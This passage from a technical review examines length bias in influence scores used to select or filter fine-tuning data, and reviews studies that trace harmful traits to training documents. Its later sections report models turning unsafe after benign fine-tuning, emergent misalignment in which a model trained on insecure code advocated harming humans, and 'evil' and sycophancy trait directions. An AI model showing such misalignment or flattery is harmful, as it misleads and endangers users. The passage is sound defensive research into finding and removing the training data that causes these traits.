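The 2025 paper on dynamic data selection by Zige Wang, Qi Zhu and others proposes what it calls a normalised influence. According to Schmidt and colleagues, it is the cosine between the query gradient and the document's Adam update, the same quantity that LESS computes at each checkpoint. The paper's power law for gradient norms motivates the correction but doesn't appear in the formula, which divides by each document's measured norm. (In their safety scores, the other Wang and colleagues normalise separately within each module of the network.)

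The dynamic method differs from LESS mainly in when it computes the scores. LESS ranks the documents once, whereas the dynamic method ranks them again at the start of every epoch and replaces the training set. In *ClusterUCB*, Wang and colleagues compared both methods with random selection on four benchmarks, using Llama-2-7B. The dynamic method averaged 38.0, LESS 36.3 and random selection 32.5.

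Both methods use the cosine, so the 1.7-point difference between them provides little evidence about the effect of length correction. Fresh scores may be more accurate, and changing the selection every epoch can also expose the model to more distinct documents over the run. Comparing against the same dynamic schedule with raw inner products would isolate the effect of the normalisation.

### Dividing a drop in loss by the initial loss

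In *Let the Target Select for Itself*, Yang, He and Cheng (2026) reverse the usual procedure by training the model briefly on examples of the target task and measuring how far the loss on each candidate document falls. For one small step, this drop is approximately $\eta\,q\cdot A$, the same inner product as before, because swapping the training text and the measured text doesn't change the result. Scoring a document therefore takes only two forward passes, with no gradient to compute or store.

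If $\ell_1$ is the document's loss after the first training step on the target and $\ell_T$ its loss at the end, the score is

$$s(z)=\frac{\ell_1(z)-\ell_T(z)}{\max\{\ell_1(z),\,\varepsilon\}}.$$

Here the subscript $T$ marks the last training step, not the document's length, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Yang and colleagues start from the first step because the initial update may mostly reflect adaptation to the format. They average each loss over the response tokens, but summing would give the same ratio whenever $\varepsilon$ has no effect, because the length cancels.

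Dividing the drop in loss by the starting loss corrects for the size of the loss, and it corrects for length only as far as loss and length are related. In the earlier example of hard-to-predict first and last tokens, the three-token response had an average loss of 3.7 and the three-hundred-token response 1.03. If both losses fall by 0.1, the relative drops are 2.7% and 9.7%, so the correction favours the longer response. It does not penalise a short response that the model already predicts well. If that response's loss falls from 0.02 to 0.01, the relative drop is 50%, although the absolute drop is tiny.

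Yang and colleagues also analyse a simplified model in which every loss is quadratic. In this model, the raw drop ranks documents exactly as an inner product does, so a document can score arbitrarily high if its signal is large enough. The relative drop cannot exceed 1 and, like the cosine, it decreases when the document contains more material unrelated to the target.

They plotted the lengths of the top 5% of documents under the raw and the relative drop, alongside each full pool. They conclude from the plots that the division normalises loss scale. They give no average lengths for this comparison, so it doesn't establish how many tokens longer or shorter the selected documents became. Their clearest evidence that the division helps comes from images with deliberately wrong labels, where it raised the share of correctly labelled target images among those selected. Images have no token count,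 and the benefit there came from penalising high-loss examples.

In tests with Llama-3.2-3B and four pools of instructions, selecting data by relative drop gave an average of 60.9 on TydiQA, compared with 59.7 for LESS and 48.1 for random selection. On MMLU and BBH, the averages of all three methods were within half a point of each other. Yang and colleagues also retrained on seven slices of the Dolly ranking for TydiQA, and performance fell from 63.6 for the highest-scoring slice to 27.3 for the lowest. The relative drop evidently predicts how useful data is for that task, although the slices may also have differed in length.

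### Scoring tokens instead of documents

All these corrections and the cosine score of Xia and colleagues start from one number per document. The role of length is easier to see when each token $t$ gets its own score, $s_t=q\cdot g_t$, and the researcher then decides how to pool the scores. Adding them gives the summed score again, and taking their mean gives the averaged score.

Other ways of pooling have their own length effects. The maximum favours long documents because they are more likely to contain an extreme token. If the token scores are pure noise with a standard deviation of 1, the expected maximum is 1.5 for 10 tokens, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. Averaging a fixed number of top tokens also favours long documents. Averaging a fixed fraction, such as the top tenth, nearly avoids this, with an expected value of 1.5 for 10 tokens and about 1.75 for long documents. But a fixed fraction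 dilutes a single striking sentence in a long document, which may be what someone tracing a trait wants to find.

To avoid the cost of computing a gradient for every token, Nagaraj, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *TRIM*, use the model's internal activations, which a forward pass produces. They give length bias as one reason for scoring tokens instead of whole documents. After a short warm-up on a random 5% of the data, the method has these steps:

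1. In a few examples of the target task, it gives each token a weight based on attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on other tokens in the text. A token gets a high weight if its own attention concentrates on few positions, or if other tokens attend to it strongly.
2. For each distinct token in those examples, it averages the model's last-layer activations over all occurrences, using these weights and reducing the weight of common tokens. The result is the token's "fingerprint".
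3. It compares every token in a candidate document with the fingerprint of the same token, by cosine similarity. A token without a fingerprint uses the most similar one available, with a penalty.
4. It pools the token scores into one score for the document.

The pooling formula is

$$S=\tfrac12\,\text{mean}(s_t)+\tfrac12\,\max(s_t)+\eta\,\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ is the share of the document's tokens that received a score and $\eta$ is a small weight, so that this term mostly breaks ties. Nagaraj and colleagues argue that such pooling doesn't directly reward short documents. That is true of the mean's expected value, but the maximum gives long documents an advantage. The advantage must level off eventually because a cosine cannot exceed 1.

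### Whether the longer selections were better

Nagaraj and colleagues compared the lengths of documents that different methods chose for the GSM8K mathematics problems. They selected from a general pool of 270,000 instructions and trained Llama-2-7B on the selected documents. TAGCOS, one of these methods, uses gradients to choose informative documents but does not use the target examples.

| Selection | Mean length in tokens | GSM8K accuracy with 5% of the pool | With 1% |
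|---|---|---|---|
| TRIM | 446 | 29.5 | 22.3 |
| LESS | 323 | 20.7 | 17.3 |
| TAGCOS | 259 | 18.7 | 17.2 |
| Random | – | 18.2 | 15.4 |

The model scored 14.0 without fine-tuning and 30.3 after training on the full pool. The longer selections had higher accuracy, and TRIM came close to the full pool's score with a twentieth of the documents.

It is much less clear that length was the reason. The amount of text is an unlikely explanation, because TRIM's 1% selection beat LESS's 5% selection, and TRIM's documents would have had to be five times as long on average to contain as much text. Nagaraj and colleagues suggest that their method finds documents with enumerations, logical connectives and step-by-step instructions, which teach the model to reason in steps. Such documents are naturally longer, so length may be only a by-product of the content that helped.

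Their explanation of why the other selections are shorter is less convincing. They point out that scores based on gradient magnitudes may favour short examples, but LESS uses the cosine, so any preference for shorter documents has to come from the direction of the gradients. The three averages also don't show whether LESS and TAGCOS chose unusually short documents or TRIM chose unusually long ones, because that requires comparing them with the pool's average length, counted the same way.

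TRIM's accuracy advantage was also specific to this task and pool. On MMLU, BBH and TydiQA, TRIM scored between 0.1 and 0.5 points higher than LESS, which is within the variation between runs for the first two and barely outside it for the third. When both methods selected half of a mathematics-only dataset, they scored 52.2 and 52.1 on GSM8K. TRIM's main advantage in those cases was speed. Selecting data for MMLU took 4.4 hours on one H200 GPU, compared with 35.8 for LESS.

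A direct test would be to choose documents from TRIM's ranking so that their lengths match those of the LESS selection, and then retrain the model on them. If the gap of almost nine points on GSM8K remained, length could not be its cause.

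## Ranking documents within length bands

A researcher can also correct for length bias by ranking each document only against others of similar length, instead of dividing every score by the same function of length. This requires no theory of how gradient norms decline with length, because the documents in each length band provide their own baseline.

### The procedure

1. Count the tokens in each document that contribute to the loss, leaving out any masked prompt.
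2. Sort the documents by length and cut the list into bands. Cutting at quantiles puts the same number of documents in each band. Cutting at equal steps of log length, such as 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63 tokens, keeps the longest document in a band at about twice the length of the shortest.
3. Convert each score into a percentile within its band, or into a z-score, which standardises it by the band's mean and standard deviation.
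4. Merge the bands into one list sorted by the converted scores, or take a quota of top documents from each band.

The three invented documents from before show the effect on averaged scores, with invented means and standard deviations for their bands:

| Document | Tokens | Averaged score | Band mean | Band standard deviation | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
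| B | 100 | 0.22 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 2.8 |
| C | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 4.0 |

C now ranks first and A ranks last. A has the highest averaged score, but that score is ordinary for a 10-token document. If scores in its band are normally distributed, about 31% of the documents there score higher.

C ranks first partly because scores in its band vary little. It exceeds its band's mean by 0.12, less than B's 0.17, and the same excess would give a z-score of only 1.2 in A's band. A z-score therefore measures how clearly a document stands out from its band, not how strong its signal is per token. Dividing the summed score by $\sqrt{T}$ serves a similar purpose but assumes independent noise, whereas banding uses the observed spread of scores.

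Ranking documents within a length band cancels any factor that they all share. If the documents all have the same length, summed and averaged gradients give identical z-scores and percentiles.

### When one band contains most of the trait documents

Merging by percentile and keeping the top 5% selects the top 5% of every band, whether the band contains hundreds of trait documents or none. With z-scores, the share selected can differ between bands, but trait documents raise the mean and standard deviation of their own band, which lowers their z-scores.

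Suppose two bands contain 1,000 documents each, with 300 trait documents in the short band and 10 in the long one. Trait documents score 5 on average and the others 0, with normal noise of standard deviation 1 in both bands, so there is no length bias to correct. The top 200 documents would then be approximately:

| Ranking | From the short band | From the long band | Trait documents among the 200 |
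|---|---|---|---|
| Unbanded score | 194 | 6 | 200 |
| z-score | 141 | 59 | 151 |
| Percentile | 100 | 100 | 110 |

The 300 trait documents raise the short band's mean to 1.5 and its standard deviation to 2.5. A typical trait document in that band has a z-score of 1.4, compared with 4.4 in the long band. About 50 irrelevant long documents outrank the typical short trait document. Using the median and the median absolute deviation instead, which extreme values affect less, would raise that document's z-score to 2.4 and reduce the number of irrelevant long documents above it to about 7.

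Another remedy is to estimate each band's mean and standard deviation from scores against unrelated queries in the same format. Trait documents shouldn't stand out in those scores, so they wouldn't distort the estimates.

Percentiles have an advantage over z-scores when the bands' distributions have different shapes. The distribution of averages over three tokens can be far from normal, so a z-score of 4 may be much more common among very short documents than among long ones. But percentiles discard the distances between scores, so if B and C each lead a band of the same size, they tie however far each is ahead of the rest of its band.

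### How many bands are enough

Statisticians call this technique subclassification, and they use it to compare treated and untreated people who differ in other ways, such as age. William Cochran found in 1968 that five subclasses remove at least 90% of the resulting bias for many continuous distributions. In 1983 Rosenbaum and Rubin relied on his finding to compare surgery with drug treatment in 1,515 heart patients, whom they divided into five equal groups by estimated probability of having surgery. Across 74 patient characteristics, the median F statistic, a measure of imbalance between the treatments, fell from 10.9 to 0.2.

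Suppose log document length is normally distributed and the average score changes linearly with it. If each band holds the same number of documents, subtracting each band's mean score removes 64% of the variance due to this trend with two bands, 90% with five and 96% with ten.

However, ranking documents requires a more thorough correction for length than comparing two averages does. With five bands, 10% of the trend's variance remains, so the remaining standard deviation is about a third of the original. About 85% of the remaining variance is in the shortest and longest bands, which cover the widest ranges of length, so splitting those two helps more than adding bands in the middle.

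Cochran's figure also applies only to the mean of the scores, not to their spread. In the noise model, the noise in an averaged score is about three times as large at 10 tokens as at 100. In a band covering that range, the shortest documents would still be overrepresented at both ends of the ranking. If the longest document in a band is only twice the length of the shortest, the noise differs by a factor of about 1.4. This favours setting the bands by log length, provided each band contains enough documents.

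Wang and Zhou (2016), in *Robust Estimation of Propensity Score Weights via Subclassification*, show that a fixed number of subclasses leaves some bias however large the sample. They recommend using as many subclasses as possible while keeping at least one treated and one untreated person in each. Influence rankings have no treated and untreated groups, so the number of bands is limited instead by how many documents are needed to estimate each band's mean and standard deviation. De Stavola and Cox (2008), in *On the consequences of overstratification*, describe the same trade-off between the risk of bias from too few strata and the possible loss of precision from too many.

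In a band of ten documents, the standard error of the mean is about a third of a standard deviation. No document among $n$ can lie more than $\sqrt{n-1}$ standard deviations above their mean, so the highest possible z-score in a band of ten is 3, and C's score of 4.0 would be impossible in a band of fewer than 17. Merging a band that has few documents with its neighbour avoids this but increases the length differences within the band.

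Band boundaries are another source of error. If a boundary falls at 100 tokens, a document of 99 tokens and one of 101 may have quite different baselines. *Developing and Applying the Propensity Score to Make Causal Inferences* cites advice to repeat an analysis with different numbers of strata. If a document stays near the top with five, ten and twenty bands, its rank probably isn't due to where a boundary fell.

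### Regressing scores on log length

Regression avoids boundaries altogether. It fits the line

$$S_i=\alpha+\beta\log T_i+r_i$$

to the scores of all documents and ranks them by the residual $r_i$, the part of the score that length does not predict. With only two numbers to estimate, the fit is stable even where documents are sparse, but it depends on the trend being straight.

In the example, average scores fall steeply between 10 and 100 tokens and hardly at all after that, so a straight line fits them poorly. A line fitted to the three band means predicts scores of 0.22, 0.11 and 0.00, which gives A, B and C residuals of 0.08, 0.11 and 0.15. Their excesses over the band means are 0.05, 0.17 and 0.12, so ranking by residual puts C first although B has the largest excess. A flexible curve would fit better.

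Subtracting even a perfect curve for the average leaves the spread of scores at each length unchanged. In the noise model, where averaged scores have no trend with length, this would hardly change the ranking, and short documents would still fill both ends. Correcting this requires a second regression that predicts the size of the residuals from length. Dividing each residual by its predicted size gives a z-score with a smoothly changing baseline.

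Rosenbaum and Rubin cite simulations in which linear adjustment increased the bias or greatly overcorrected it. This happened when the true relation was curved and the variable being adjusted for varied much more in one group than in the other. Similar conditions could arise if the trait documents are nearly uniform in length but the dataset's lengths vary widely. Regression within each band is a useful compromise because a straight line only has to fit over a short range of lengths.

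### Truncating documents instead

Truncating documents before scoring them reduces differences in length. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) did this in *Spokes* when selecting varied pretraining documents. In a preliminary check with text embeddings, which are vectors that represent a document's content, the selected documents averaged 827 tokens, against 1,230 for a random sample. They then cut every document to at most 768 tokens, close to the median of 710, before computing its representation. After this change, the documents selected by embeddings averaged 1,136 tokens at full length, and those selected by gradients averaged 1,482.

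They attribute the gradient selection's greater length to the natural diversity of the data, since every document had the same truncation limit. But a limit near the median leaves about half the documents at their original lengths, so length could still affect their gradients. They also don't report the gradient selection's length without truncation, so the limit's effect on gradients is unknown.

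For influence scores, truncation also leaves out text that the model trained on. It would not remove the length difference between a three-token answer and a three-hundred-token one unless the limit were extremely low. Banding keeps each document's whole gradient and changes only which documents it is compared with.

### A test on mathematics data

No published study appears to have tested length bands on influence scores for a behavioural trait. The closest test, by Su, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Refreshing Less, Selecting Better*, concerns mathematics. They mixed 5,000 GSM8K problems with 5,000 Dolly documents, ranked them for GSM8K with LESS-style scores, and fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on 1,000 selected documents. Their length bands were four groups of equal size, with the same quota for each. The table gives accuracy on 200 GSM8K problems, from one training run per rule:

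| Selection rule | Without length bands | With length bands |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores in the whole pool | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Equal quotas for GSM8K and Dolly | 41.0% | 65.5% |
| z-scores within each source | 53.5% | 61.5% |

Length bands alone made the result worse, and the selection still consisted entirely of GSM8K problems. The bands helped only when combined with a correction for source. The 8-point gain with z-scores could easily be chance, because retraining on an identical selection changed accuracy on the full test by up to 8.9 points. The 24.5-point gain with quotas is much harder to attribute to chance.

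It isn't clear that removing length bias produced the gain. The plain ranking had favoured a narrow middle range of lengths, mostly 30 to 66 words, so ranking within bands added both shorter and longer documents, and the benefit may have come from that variety. Su and colleagues also measured length by counting the words in the whole conversation rather than the tokens in the loss.

They attribute part of the plain ranking's failure to its narrow range of lengths. As evidence, they report that random documents with the same lengths gave an average accuracy of 32.3% on the full test, compared with 38.9% for ordinary random documents. But this control changed the source of the documents as well as their length. In the two pools for which they report sources, 77% and 84% of the length-matched documents came from GSM8K, compared with about half of the ordinary random ones. In one of the three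 pools, the length-matched documents also did better than the ordinary random ones.

The advantage of the banded selection also did not carry over to another model. Mistral-7B reached 39.7% after training on the documents chosen for Qwen with source and length quotas, and 42.7% after training on random ones.

### When length is part of the signal

Ranking within length bands can remove real effects along with bias. If most of the documents that make a model malicious are one-line insults, the high average of the short band is an important finding, and subtracting it hides that. In the two-band example, there was no bias to remove, yet z-scores replaced 49 of the 200 trait documents with irrelevant ones, and percentiles replaced 90. Long documents can be ranked too low in the same way when training really did give them more weight.

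A band's average score combines any length bias with whatever real effect documents of that length share, and the scores alone can't separate the two. Banding is still useful for finding documents that are unusual for their length. This helps someone reading through a dataset for suspicious examples, who might otherwise see only short answers. Someone who wants to weaken a trait by removing documents needs an estimate of their total effect, so an unbanded score that matches the training run is a better starting point.

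Publishing both the banded and unbanded lists shows where they differ. A document near the top of both has a high score that its length doesn't explain. Document A ranks near the top only in the unbanded list, because high scores are common among documents of its length, while Document C rises to the top only after banding. Reading the documents whose rankings differ, or retraining with and without them, can show whether the short band's high average reflects the trait.

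The comparison should focus on the top of the lists, because highly correlated rankings can still select different documents. When Su and colleagues compared scores from gradients computed at two checkpoints, one pair of rankings had a correlation of 0.976 but shared only 78% of their top 1,000 documents. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.952 between the summed and per-token versions of their gradient-free score for malicious responses, but the top group averaged 42 tokens under the summed version and 36 under the per-token version.

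Length statistics for the selected documents are also easy to report. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) reports them for preference data, in which each example pairs a chosen response with a rejected one. The chosen response was the shorter one in 40.3% of all pairs, in 80.6% of the 10% that TracIn ranked highest, and in 41.7% of the top 90%. Checking only the top 90% would have shown almost no skew.

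## Which documents surface for a behavioural trait

A ranking for a behavioural trait is hard to check because there is usually no list of the documents that gave the model the trait. Researchers instead remove or keep documents according to their scores, retrain the model and measure how often it shows the trait. Several recent studies have done this for harmful behaviour, and some also looked at document length.

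### Short answers and unsafe behaviour

Wang and colleagues studied how fine-tuning on harmless instructions can make a model less safe. Their method, SQSD (Sample-Level Quantification of Safety Degradation), uses two directions in parameter space in place of a query gradient. The danger direction is the change in a model's parameters after training on 3,000 unsafe examples, and the safety direction is the change after training on preferences for safe answers. A document scores high if one training step on it moves the parameters more in the danger direction than in the safety direction.

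A model's parameters are spread over many separate matrices, or modules. If $\Delta W_m(z)$ is the update that document $z$ causes in module $m$, and $V_m$ is the part of a direction that lies in that module, the score is

$$\text{SQSD}(z)=\sum_m\Big[\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),V_m^{\text{danger}}\big)-\cos\big(\Delta W_m(z),V_m^{\text{safety}}\big)\Big].$$

This is module-wise normalisation. Like an ordinary cosine, it gives the same score for summed and averaged gradients, but it weights every module equally. Suppose a document's update has norm 10 and cosine 0.1 with the danger direction in one module, and norm 1 and cosine 0.6 in another. Dividing the combined inner product of 1.6 by the norm of the whole update gives 0.16, most of it from the first module. Module-wise normalisation adds the two cosines and gives 0.7, of which the second module contributes 0.6.

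To test the scores, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B separately on five groups of 1,000 Dolly documents, ordered from highest to lowest score. They measured the rate of unsafe answers to harmful questions, with and without the normalisation.

| Group | Unsafe answers, normalised scores | Unsafe answers, unnormalised scores |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 71.27% | 13.09% |
| Second | 29.45% | 31.64% |
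| Third | 10.18% | 41.27% |
| Fourth | 7.27% | 16.91% |
| Lowest scores | 2.55% | 0.55% |

Without normalisation, the most harmful group was in the middle of the ranking. The short responses in the top group, 12 tokens on average, did comparatively little damage.

Wang and colleagues also ranked the documents by response length alone. The group averaging 3 tokens had the lowest rate of unsafe answers, 1.82%, and the rate did not vary consistently with length across the groups. (Elsewhere in the paper, the shortest thousand responses have 4 to 9 tokens, so the paper may count tokens in two different ways.) In this dataset, then, the high unnormalised scores of short responses did not reflect an unusually large effect on safety.

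Another possible explanation for the low rate is that a model trained on three-token answers learns to reply in a word or two, which may rarely be enough for a classifier to label harmful. The finding also may not hold for other models. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety*, found that Llama-2-7B-Chat became much less safe after fine-tuning on very short answers.

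The table is good evidence that normalising improved the ranking, but weaker evidence that length was the reason, because normalisation also rebalances the modules and removes differences in gradient size that have causes other than length. Wang and colleagues do not report response lengths for the normalised ranking, which would show how far the top group moved away from short answers.

Normalisation alone was also not enough. Another score in the same study scales each document's whole gradient to norm 1 and compares it with the gradients of a few harmful and safe examples. With Qwen3-8B and Dolly, its top group led to 3.45% unsafe answers and its middle group to 38.73%. A score with an explicit length term also put its groups in no clear order, with rates of 48.36%, 34.73%, 7.27%, 36.36% and 20.91%. Both scores differ from SQSD in what they compare a document with and in how they handle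 length, so their failures cannot be attributed to the length correction.

Across three models, two datasets and two danger directions, the rate of unsafe answers fell steadily from the first group to the last in 10 of 12 cases. This probably overstates how well the method would do on new data. In three cases, the checkpoint ranked first by Wang and colleagues' criterion gave scores that failed to predict the outcome, so they used a different one. The comparison with and without normalisation doesn't have this problem, because the first-ranked checkpoint worked for Qwen3-8B and Dolly.

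### Confident bad advice

Emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task, is hard to trace by reading the training data. Betley and others found in 2025 that a model trained to write insecure code also began to advocate harming humans, although the code contained nothing on that subject (cited in Epifano, *Correct, Don't Delete*, 2026).

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) asked whether some harmful documents contribute more to emergent misalignment than others. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, and repeated the experiment with advice about cars and education. They then collected ten answers to each of 44 unrelated questions. A judge model rated each answer from 0 (misaligned) to 9 (aligned), and answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

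Their trait query uses both good and bad answers. If $s_j$ is the rating of answer $r_j$ and $\bar s$ is the average rating for that question, the query gradient is, in outline,

$$\bar g=\sum_j(\bar s-s_j)\,g(r_j).$$

Misaligned answers get positive weights and aligned answers get negative ones. The weights for each question's ten answers add up to zero, so anything the answers share cancels out. Paulo and colleagues chose this design to keep features such as giving advice or writing in English from affecting the ranking. It should also remove the gradient of a typical first or last token, which could otherwise systematically favour short documents, but it doesn't reduce the noise in a short document's own gradient.

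They scored each document in two ways. One was the cosine similarity between its gradient and the query gradient at the final checkpoint. The other was an influence function with EK-FAC, the approximation of the Hessian that Grosse and colleagues used. They then removed a fifth of the documents and retrained, with four random initialisations and three data orders, for 12 runs per condition. The results for career advice, using influence functions, were:

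| Documents removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45% |
| Random 20% | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential 20% | About 40% |
| Least influential 20% | Almost 55% |

Twelve runs were enough to detect these changes. With 440 answers per model, a rate of 45% has a standard error of 2.4 points from chance variation in the answers alone. A difference of 5 points between two single runs could therefore easily be noise, but the standard error of the difference between two 12-run averages is about 1 point. Variation between training runs increases these errors somewhat.

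Removing harmful advice made the model worse. This can happen because, under the batch formula for deleting a document, the effect depends on how the document compares with the rest of the data. Every document in this dataset gives bad advice, so removing the mildest fifth makes the remaining mixture more harmful on average, while removing a random fifth leaves the average unchanged.

The ranking was informative in the middle as well as at the ends. Paulo and colleagues trained on separate tenths of the data and found that misalignment generally fell from the most influential tenth to the least, though not at every step. Compared with a random tenth, the top tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points and the bottom tenth lowered it by about 20. EK-FAC worked slightly better than cosine similarity across the three datasets.

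The top-ranked documents tend to be confident and plainly wrong. One tells a mobile developer who wants to move into research to wait for an invitation to join NASA as a lead scientist. Documents near the bottom of the ranking often just give poor advice, such as recommending a beginner's Excel class to an experienced analyst who asked for rigorous courses in risk analysis. A model's ratings of overconfidence and wrongness correlated moderately with the influence scores, but selecting documents by these ratings changed misalignment less than selecting them by influence did.

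Neither length nor training loss was a good guide to which documents caused misalignment. When Paulo and colleagues removed the longest or the shortest documents, misalignment changed little in any of the three datasets.

This result is probably weak evidence about datasets with a wide range of lengths. The paper gives no length statistics, but its appendix lists ten of the most influential career replies and ten of the least influential. They range from 27 to 70 words, a factor of less than three. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the noise model with its usual values predicts an averaged gradient norm only 36% larger for the shortest reply than for the longest. That is far less than the earlier factor of five between answers of 3 and 300 tokens.

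Even so, the top ten replies are shorter, averaging about 41 words against 54 for the bottom ten. Blunt advice takes fewer words than half-reasonable advice, so content may explain the difference. Twenty replies, chosen for illustration, are too few to tell.

### Filtering a large instruction dataset

*Follow the Gradient* applies a trait ranking to Tulu 3, a collection of 939,343 instruction documents whose lengths vary much more. It uses gradients from a small model, Qwen 3 0.6B, to rank the documents by how closely they align with a set of 43,469 unsafe responses. It then removes the most aligned 20% and fine-tunes four other models on the rest. The table gives the rate of unsafe answers on the paper's main safety test, averaged over three runs.

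| Model | Full dataset | Random 20% removed | 20% removed by a model judge | 20% removed by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 47.3% | 37.0% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 38.0% | 40.0% | 39.0% | 30.3% |
| Olmo 2 1B | 48.3% | 48.0% | 46.3% | 41.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.7% | 9.7% | 8.7% | 7.0% |

Gradient filtering gave the lowest rate for every model. The random column matters most for the largest model, where removing random documents lowered the rate by 2 points. Gradient filtering lowered it by 4.7 points compared with the full dataset, so only 2.7 of those points are due to the choice of documents.

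Removing more documents did not always lower the rate further. For Llama 3.2 1B, removing 10% of documents lowered the rate from 38.0% to 33.7%, and removing 20% lowered it to 30.3%, but removing 40% raised it to 39.0%. Testing only one cut-off can miss such a reversal.

Removed documents were 20% to 40% shorter than kept ones in six of 11 major subsets. They were 3% to 5% shorter in three subsets, and 3% and 11% longer in the other two. *Follow the Gradient* concludes that the filter was not simply choosing short examples, and the small differences in the last five subsets support that conclusion.

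The comparison could still miss some length bias. If noise puts short documents at both ends of a ranking, those at the bottom stay in the kept data and lower its average length. Comparing the top, middle and bottom of the ranking separately would reveal this. Comparing documents within subsets also leaves out differences between subsets. The filter removed only 7.9% of NuminaMath, a subset of worked mathematical solutions, but over 30% of several other subsets, and the list of length differences doesn't include NuminaMath.

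It is unclear whether the final removal scores were normalised. The formula ranks documents by the plain inner product of each document's gradient and the average gradient of a cluster of unsafe responses. The accompanying text compares this calculation with clustering by cosine similarity "after normalizing" by both norms, but doesn't state that the removal scores were normalised this way. An earlier test of the method on mathematics did scale each gradient to norm 1.

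With raw, averaged gradients, Xia and colleagues selected documents a fifth to a tenth as long as average, whereas the documents removed in this study were at most 40% shorter than those kept. The smaller difference fits a normalised score better, but it could also arise because the study removed 20% of a dataset while Xia and colleagues selected only 5%, so short documents at the very top of the ranking would affect the average less. The study is therefore evidence about the filter as a whole and isn't evidence for or against a particular length correction.

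The filter also removed about 40% of documents in two subsets that include refusals of harmful requests, twice the overall rate. In one of these subsets, the example of a removed document is a one-sentence refusal, while the kept example is a longer refusal. The target was built only from unsafe responses, without subtracting safe ones, so a refusal could score highly because it answers the same kind of request. Subtracting safe responses might not fix this. A baseline that did so left Qwen 3 1.7B with 46.3% unsafe answers, compared with 37.0% for the simpler score.

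*Follow the Gradient* also tested emergent misalignment, but without retraining. It compared the gradients of 6,000 insecure-code documents and 6,000 closely matched secure ones with those of a misaligned model's harmful answers. A random insecure document scored higher than a random secure one 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model and 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model. For the same models before insecure-code training, the figures were 43.1% and 55.2%. A simple length difference between the two kinds of code is unlikely to explain the Mistral result, because it would probably have produced similar figures before and after training.

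### Directions for "evil" and sycophancy

Kowal and colleagues compared conventional influence functions with their own method, Concept Influence, which uses the gradient of the model's activation along a direction that represents a trait instead of the gradient of the loss on a response. They tested two traits, "evil" and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery), in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Each of the four training datasets was half harmless and half harmful, and the harmful half contained bad medical advice, insecure code, extreme opinions or mathematical mistakes.

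Removing the highest-scoring documents substantially lowered the trait scores. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make Qwen much more "evil" than training on the whole mixture. For insecure code, the selected part produced an evil score about ten times as high as the full dataset's, which was near 1 out of 100. Concept Influence generally outperformed conventional influence functions.

Kowal and colleagues do not report document lengths or compare normalisations, so length could have contributed to the difference between the methods. The scores from their two gradient methods were only moderately correlated, between 0.37 and 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Changing how the query represents the trait can evidently reorder documents a great deal, even with the same training gradients.

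They also ranked Open Assistant 1, a collection of real conversations, and trained Qwen2-7B on the documents that seemed safest. Simply comparing each document's activations with the "evil" direction gave the best result. The model trained on 5% of the data scored the same for following instructions as the one trained on the full dataset, and its evil score was 0.8 instead of 2.3. A random 5% with the same lengths would have been a useful control.

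### Corrections tested on the same trait

| Study | Scores compared by retraining | Evidence about length |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | SQSD with and without module-wise normalisation | Length-only ranking; lengths under unnormalised scores |
| Paulo and colleagues | Cosine similarity and EK-FAC | Removal by length alone |
| *Follow the Gradient* | One gradient filter, a filter that subtracts safe responses, and a model judge | Lengths of removed and kept documents by subset |
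| Kowal and colleagues | Influence functions, Concept Influence and two activation scores | None |

Only the first row compares the same score with and without a correction that removes the effect of length. Cosine similarity and EK-FAC differ in how they treat curvature, and Paulo and colleagues specify normalisation only for the cosine. Jiao and colleagues did compare the raw inner product with the cosine for finding hidden unsafe documents, but they measured detection rather than the effect of removing the documents.

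The score that best detects bad documents is not always the best for choosing which ones to remove before retraining. Paulo and colleagues mixed good and bad advice in equal parts and tested how well different scores identified the bad half. WildGuard, a safety classifier, scored a bad document above a good one 99.98% of the time, compared with 91.71% for EK-FAC. Yet removing the top fifth of documents by EK-FAC score lowered misalignment slightly more than removing the top fifth by WildGuard score, so EK-FAC was better at finding the bad advice that contributed most to misalignment.

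None of the studies cited here used retraining on a behavioural trait to compare division by a function of length, length bands and regression on log length. They also do not show whether module-wise normalisation works better than an ordinary cosine with the same trait query.

### Designing a fair test

A test of length corrections needs data in which the trait varies and appears in both short and long documents, so that length alone can't identify it. The researcher should choose the corrections before seeing any retraining results, to avoid tuning them towards a preferred ranking.

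Before any retraining, the researcher can report the median document length at the top, middle and bottom of each score's ranking, which takes less compute than retraining. Short documents at both ends of a raw averaged ranking, for example, would suggest noise.

The next check is how many documents two rankings share in their top 20%. Two unrelated rankings would share about a fifth of them by chance. Even the same method gives different rankings when training starts from a different random seed, and Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between them. If a length correction changes the list less than a new seed does, its effect will be hard to detect.

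With 5,900 documents, for example, the top 20% contains 1,180. If two such lists share 85% of their documents, only 177 in each list differ. Removing the 1,180 most influential documents changed misalignment by about 5 points. If the effect were proportional, removing 177 would change it by less than 1 point, which would be barely detectable even with 12 runs. Training separately on the documents unique to each list would give a clearer comparison.

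Retraining experiments should include a ranking by length alone, with the shortest documents removed in one condition and the longest in another. If a gradient score does no better than token count, it adds nothing useful for that trait.

It should also include length-matched random removal. For every document that the score removes, this control removes a random document of similar length. If $p$ is the rate of trait answers after each kind of removal, the advantage over ordinary random removal splits into two parts:

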